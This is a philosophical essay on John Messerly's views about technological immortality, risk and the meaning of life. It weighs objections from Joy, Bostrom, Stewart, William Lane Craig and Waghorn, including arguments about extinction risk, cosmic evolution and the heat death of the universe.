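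### "There is no risk-free way to proceed"

Messerly does discuss danger to everyone in one paragraph of the Salon essay. He concedes that the technologies that may make us immortal also bring "robotic police and unmanned planes". He says that no course can guarantee that we avoid a nightmarish future: "There is no risk-free way to proceed." He adds that the future will come regardless, and that all we can do is our best.

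The first claim is true, and neither Joy nor Bostrom denies it. They disagree with people like Messerly about which risks to take, and a statement that applies equally to every option can't help us choose between them. Joy happens to supply two numbers that show how much it leaves out. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Neither course is risk-free, but one risk is a hundred thousand times the other. (Leslie's figure is a philosopher's judgment and not a measurement, so the ratio is only as good as that.)

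The claim that the future will come regardless is harder to defend. Some future will come, but Joy and Bostrom want to influence which one. Bostrom would slow down the more dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect us. He would prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help us handle nanotechnology, but not the reverse. He might be wrong about that order, but the question has right and wrong answers.

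Messerly doesn't really believe that our choices make no difference to technology either, since he complains that accepting death holds up progress. If people's attitudes can slow down research on ageing, then attitudes, laws and budgets can presumably slow down research on dangerous machines. Kurzweil, who is at least as hopeful as Messerly, puts it better. According to MIT News, he told his audience in 2025 that the threats of AI are real and that we have a duty to realise the promise of new technologies "while controlling the peril".

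Messerly could have made a stronger argument from his own figures. If 150,000 people die every day, about 55 million die every year, so each year's delay in defeating death could mean up to that many deaths. That is a serious loss, and Joy mentions the promise of longer lives without weighing it this way. But the same arithmetic can also support delay. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them on average. That would justify waiting almost a year and a half, even on the generous assumption that the technology would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Counting future generations would justify a longer wait. Whether Messerly should side with Joy therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which he doesn't estimate.

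## Can technology or cosmic evolution make life meaningful?

Messerly is willing to take chances with technology because he thinks it could make life fully meaningful. He gives his reasoning briefly in the essay that Reasonable Faith quotes, and at more length in his September 2015 essay for the IEET. It goes like this:

1. A life can be meaningful even though it ends.
2. A life that ends can't be fully meaningful, because the amount of meaning in it is limited. Complete meaning requires infinite time and also infinite goodness.
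3. Science might supply both. It might overcome death, and it might then enlarge consciousness without limit.
4. Nothing guarantees this. Science might instead bring about a dystopia or destroy us, and even if our descendants have a glorious future, we may not be part of it.
5. So we know how life could be ultimately meaningful, but not whether it is or ever will be.

Messerly draws a modest conclusion but makes a bold claim about science. He supports the claim by asking, if science can overcome death, "why can't it infinitely enlarge consciousness?" One answer is that these are different problems, and solving the first wouldn't show that anyone could solve the second.

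Stopping ageing would not provide infinite time either. Suppose a woman who never ages has a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. She would live for about 2,000 years on average, and her chance of living forever would be zero. She would have a chance of living forever only if her yearly risk shrank fast enough that the risks over an endless future added up to a finite total. A pill that stopped ageing would not help with that, but backup copies of her mind might, if they counted as her.

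Messerly also doesn't explain what he means by "infinite qualitative goodness." Even a mildly pleasant life would contain an infinite total of goodness if it never ended, so he must want something more, perhaps experience that keeps getting better without limit.

### Is the universe getting more meaningful?

In a paper he looked back on in September 2015, Messerly concluded, roughly, that cosmic evolution left him awestruck but that we have good reasons to doubt that a more meaningful reality is unfolding. He resisted inferring from the emergence of minds, music and friendship that the universe is heading somewhere good, and that our lives have meaning because we are part of it.

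His peers generally thought he had been too cautious. A European philosopher agreed that the rational course was to alternate between hope and scepticism, but said that most people would be better off believing in a grand cosmic vision, such as that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought evolution was converging on God. The philosopher thought scepticism could be left to scholars, and that it did nobody any good to preach the heat death of the universe, the predicted final state in which no usable energy remains to sustain life or machines.

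An English psychologist told Messerly that reading the paper was almost a religious experience. He liked its vision, which put neither God nor humanity at the centre. He said that our small efforts to improve things might come to nothing, but that the idea of progress helps us decide which way to go. It didn't bother him that he would not be there to see the result.

The philosopher's advice is about what it would be good for people to believe, but the benefits of a belief are no evidence that it is true. Messerly does not follow the advice. He accepts that consciousness, beauty and meaning have emerged and might increase exponentially, but says that none of this implies that they will. He is right, because trends can stop. Children grow taller every year for many years, but they do not keep growing throughout adulthood. To know when a trend will stop, we need to know what causes it.

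Messerly still thinks we can hope that our descendants will live more meaningful lives and that science will save us. Such hopes help us to "brave the struggle of life" and keep a better future possible. This seems a sensible use of hope. A patient who hopes her treatment will work is more likely to keep taking it, which may help her recover, but her hope isn't evidence that the drug works. Messerly likewise treats hope as a reason to keep trying, not as evidence that we will succeed.

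### John Stewart's trajectory

John Stewart, a member of the Brussels research group with which Messerly is affiliated, thinks he knows what causes the trend. In *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe*, Stewart (2010) begins with a familiar sequence. Molecular processes combined into simple cells, simple cells into complex ones, complex cells into organisms and organisms into societies. Human beings went from family groups to tribes to city states. Each time, independent things became parts of a larger cooperative whole.

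Stewart argues that successful cooperatives have a manager, which restrains cheats and rewards contributors. This is his reply to the usual objection that cheats should ruin cooperation by taking the benefits without contributing. DNA manages a body's cells in this way, and governments manage citizens. Managers can keep some of the gains, so natural selection favors those that organise cooperation well. Larger groups also command more resources, and groups with more "evolvability", the capacity to discover effective adaptations, can cope with a wider range of problems. Stewart therefore expects life to move towards larger cooperatives and greater evolvability, though with much stalling and backtracking.

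Stewart acknowledges that the view that evolution has no direction became widely accepted among biologists. He says that no evidence ever conclusively ruled out a direction, and that the founders of modern evolutionary theory kept talk of progress out of their field to make it look more scientific.

On Stewart's own account, however, the trend stalls once a single global society forms, because that society has no competitors to push it further. People might go on using artificial intelligence and genetic engineering to satisfy "stone age" desires, and evolution would advance only if they chose to advance it. Stewart thinks they would have a reason to, because our universe may belong to a larger process in which universes reproduce by means of intelligent life. Humanity would then have a function, as an eye does. He calls this only a possibility, but he wants us to start preparing now because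 he thinks that any other action will, in the long run, leave everything as if we had never lived.

In *The meaning of life in a universe whose ultimate origins are unknown*, Stewart (2026) still holds that people who help humanity guide its own evolution fulfil roles that are meaningful "in a much larger scheme of things". He now considers many possible origins of the universe, including innumerable hypotheses about God, and finds that they broadly support the same conclusion.

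Neither Stewart nor Messerly guarantees a good future, but they disagree about whether the direction of evolution gives our lives meaning. Messerly's caution seems wiser, because a ruthless empire could be large and adaptable without being good. Messerly also asks how being part of a god's plan would make a person's life meaningful, and he could ask the same about Stewart's larger process.

Stewart would answer that he isn't deriving values from facts alone, because intelligent beings probably already want, at the deepest level, to contribute to something that lasts. That may persuade people who do want this, but someone who would rather relieve pain now than help a universe reproduce isn't obviously mistaken, even if the relief is temporary.

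### What are we supposed to do?

The purpose Messerly assigns to people doesn't depend on evolution having one. He says our purpose is to reduce, and ideally remove, "all constraints on our being", including the limits of our minds, bodies and characters. It is also to reshape the world so that meaning can emerge. In practice, he says, this means being better thinkers, friends, lovers, artists and parents, and caring for the planet.

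When Messerly talks of abolishing "all constraints", he probably means failings such as selfishness, which stop us from being good, since he also wants us to become more virtuous. The phrase can't be quite right if taken literally, because a promise to a friend is a constraint, and abolishing it would make you a worse friend. His list of what he wants more of, including knowledge, love, joy and beauty, is a better guide to his view than this phrase.

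On Messerly's account, an engineer who spends forty years bringing clean water to poor towns, raises two children and dies at 75 has lived a meaningful life, even if she dies long before anyone becomes posthuman. She was good at several of the things on his list and played her small part in making the world better. Because of her work, some children who would have died of cholera grew up, and nothing that happens later can change that.

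But Messerly also writes that if we, meaning humanity, don't fulfil our purpose, "then life wasn't fully meaningful". If people destroy themselves in 2200, the engineer's life will have been part of a failure. If they succeed, and "if somehow we are a part of that meaningful reality", her life was "deeply meaningful".

Events after your death might affect how meaningful your life was. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Meaning of Life* gives the example of Van Gogh, whose paintings became famous after he died. Waghorn (2024), in *Death Prevents Our Lives from Being Meaningful*, imagines learning that a bomb is about to destroy a hospital you spent ten years building. He thinks the hospital's destruction makes your life less meaningful even though you could not have prevented it.

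A critic of the philosopher Philip Goff points out in *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that a vote counts the same whether the candidate wins or loses. If meaning depends on what you contribute, the engineer's contribution is the same whatever others do with it. If it depends on succeeding at what you set out to do, later events could take some of it away, but she set out to provide clean water and did. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks the future matters more than this, because our lives would have very little meaning left if humanity were about to go extinct. Even if he is right, the engineer would only need humanity to survive, which it could do without becoming posthuman.

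The difficulty is the word "somehow". If the engineer is part of the posthuman future because her work helped to bring it about, then she can be part of it while dead, and it is less clear why she needed to live forever. If she has to be there in person, someone would have to bring her back to life, and Messerly doesn't say how. He may intend two levels of success, since he says our descendants would live "fully" meaningful lives and ours would be "deeply" meaningful. That would be consistent, but the engineer's life would still lack complete meaning however well things went.

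### Craig's reply

William Lane Craig replied to Messerly in April 2015, five months before the essay on cosmic evolution. According to Reasonable Faith, he called the hope of technological immortality "a fairy story". He argued that the sun will eventually expand and incinerate the earth, and that moving to other planets or galaxies will only delay the end, because the stars will go out and energy will run down until machines, like bodies, stop working.

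This is a serious problem for Messerly, and admitting that there are no guarantees doesn't solve it, because that only concedes that we might fail. If the heat death is certain and nobody can escape it, then we know that technology won't give anyone infinite time. Messerly had also said, in the article that provoked Craig, that science would "probably" provide immortality. His September essay quotes the philosopher who would rather not preach the heat death, but Messerly doesn't say there what he thinks about it.

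Someone could reply on his behalf that our physics may be wrong. Stewart, discussing what intelligence might do beyond our universe, recalls Lord Kelvin's "proof" in 1895 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. But birds already showed that such flight was possible, while no organism or machine has ever got around the second law of thermodynamics, on which Craig relies. Still, the heat death is so far away that it would leave time for lives of billions of years, so it counts against infinite life but hardly at all against research on ageing.

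Craig next objects that enlarging a consciousness doesn't make it good, since "you could have an evil infinite consciousness". He is right, and his point resembles Bostrom's that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Messerly can reply that he never ruled out a dystopia, but he had suggested that science might supply infinite goodness by enlarging consciousness, and Craig shows that the goodness would have to come from something else. In September Messerly includes moral improvement in our purpose, which helps his case, though he still expects the way forward to become clearer as we reach "higher states of being and consciousness".

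Craig also asks how Messerly knows what the purpose of life is, since "he just asserts it". This is fair, and the September essay restates the purpose without adding much argument for it. Messerly could argue that love and knowledge are good, that our limitations prevent us from having more of them, and that we therefore have reason to reduce those limitations. That would show that his purpose is worthwhile, but not that it is *the* purpose of life, or that someone who lived quietly and kindly within her limits had missed it.

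Finally, Craig says that theism meets both of Messerly's conditions, because God is infinitely good and people who live with God forever have infinite time. This seems right if Craig's God exists and grants eternal life, and God could presumably survive the heat death of the universe. Messerly complains that it isn't clear how a god grounds meaning, but he doesn't explain how infinite goodness would do so either, which weakens his complaint somewhat.

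Craig doesn't answer Messerly's other complaint, that religious claims may be false. He compares what theism would provide if it were true with what technology is likely to provide, and he doesn't argue in the podcast that God exists. A fair comparison would account for how likely each is to provide what is claimed for it.

Messerly and Craig may want different things. Wakeman (2025), in *Ultimacy's meaning for meaning ultimately*, argues that for Christians God determines what meaning is, rather than adding a quantity of it to life. Messerly writes as though science could produce infinite goodness if it had long enough. For Craig, infinite goodness is a person, whom no amount of technology could produce.

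### Why infinity?

The heat death threatens complete meaning only if such meaning requires eternity. Messerly says it does, because mortal lives are "limited in quantity". According to *The Meaning of Life*, philosophers widely accept that meaning comes in degrees, and some argue that if a finite life of love and discovery is meaningful, an eternity of both would be more so. But this doesn't show that meaning must be infinite to be complete. Even if more money would always make you better off, it wouldn't follow that your savings were incomplete until they were infinite.

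Waghorn offers a better argument. If you find meaning in a loving relationship, then, leaving aside boredom and failing health, you have reason to want it to continue and no reason to want it to stop at whatever point you happen to die. If the meaning keeps adding up, any finite amount is negligible compared with the infinite amount you could have had. Waghorn concludes that a life that ends isn't meaningful "on balance", a harsher verdict than Messerly's.

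One could object that nobody can have infinite life, so we shouldn't measure ourselves against it. Waghorn replies that it is reasonable to regret limits we can't remove, as people regretted that nobody could survive rabies once the disease had set in. That seems right, but it doesn't show that what we do have is negligible.

Eighty years and eighty million years are equally negligible compared with infinity. If that is the right comparison, a pill that let everyone live for a million years would bring us no closer to complete meaning, which is awkward for someone who wants the pill. Messerly avoids Waghorn's conclusion by judging lives by an ordinary standard when he calls them meaningful and by an infinite one when he says they are not fully meaningful. This is consistent, but it means that falling short of the infinite standard is not much of a criticism of a life. Wakeman describes Iddo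 Landau's view that we should ask whether our lives are worthwhile enough instead of judging them by perfection.

Waghorn suspects there may be no greatest possible amount of meaning, just as there is no largest number, because there could always be more. He thinks this might explain why no answer to the question of life's meaning seems fully satisfying, and Messerly did find all five of his answers inadequate.

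Other philosophers argue that living forever would take meaning away. In the best-known argument, Bernard Williams claims that an immortal life would eventually become boring. Another argument is that a life without an ending would have no shape, like a novel that never stops. John Martin Fischer replies that such a life could resemble a series of short stories that build on each other.

A third argument is that a person can do only a limited number of things, so anyone who lived forever would have to repeat themselves. Messerly has an unusually good answer, because he wants consciousness to grow as well as last. A mind of fixed size can be in only so many states and must eventually repeat them, but a mind that kept growing would not have to. It would have to grow forever, though, and its need for energy would grow with it, so the heat death of the universe is again a problem.

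Buben argues in *The Hope of Meaningful Immortality* that an endless existence offers more hope of meaning than a finite one, partly because dying destroys the sense of value a person has built up. Messerly could agree with this and drop the claim about completeness. If death is bad because it stops people who still have things worth living for, they need a life with no fixed end that they can leave when they choose. That life might last 300 years or three million, and the heat death of the universe would be a problem only for people who were still enjoying life when it came.
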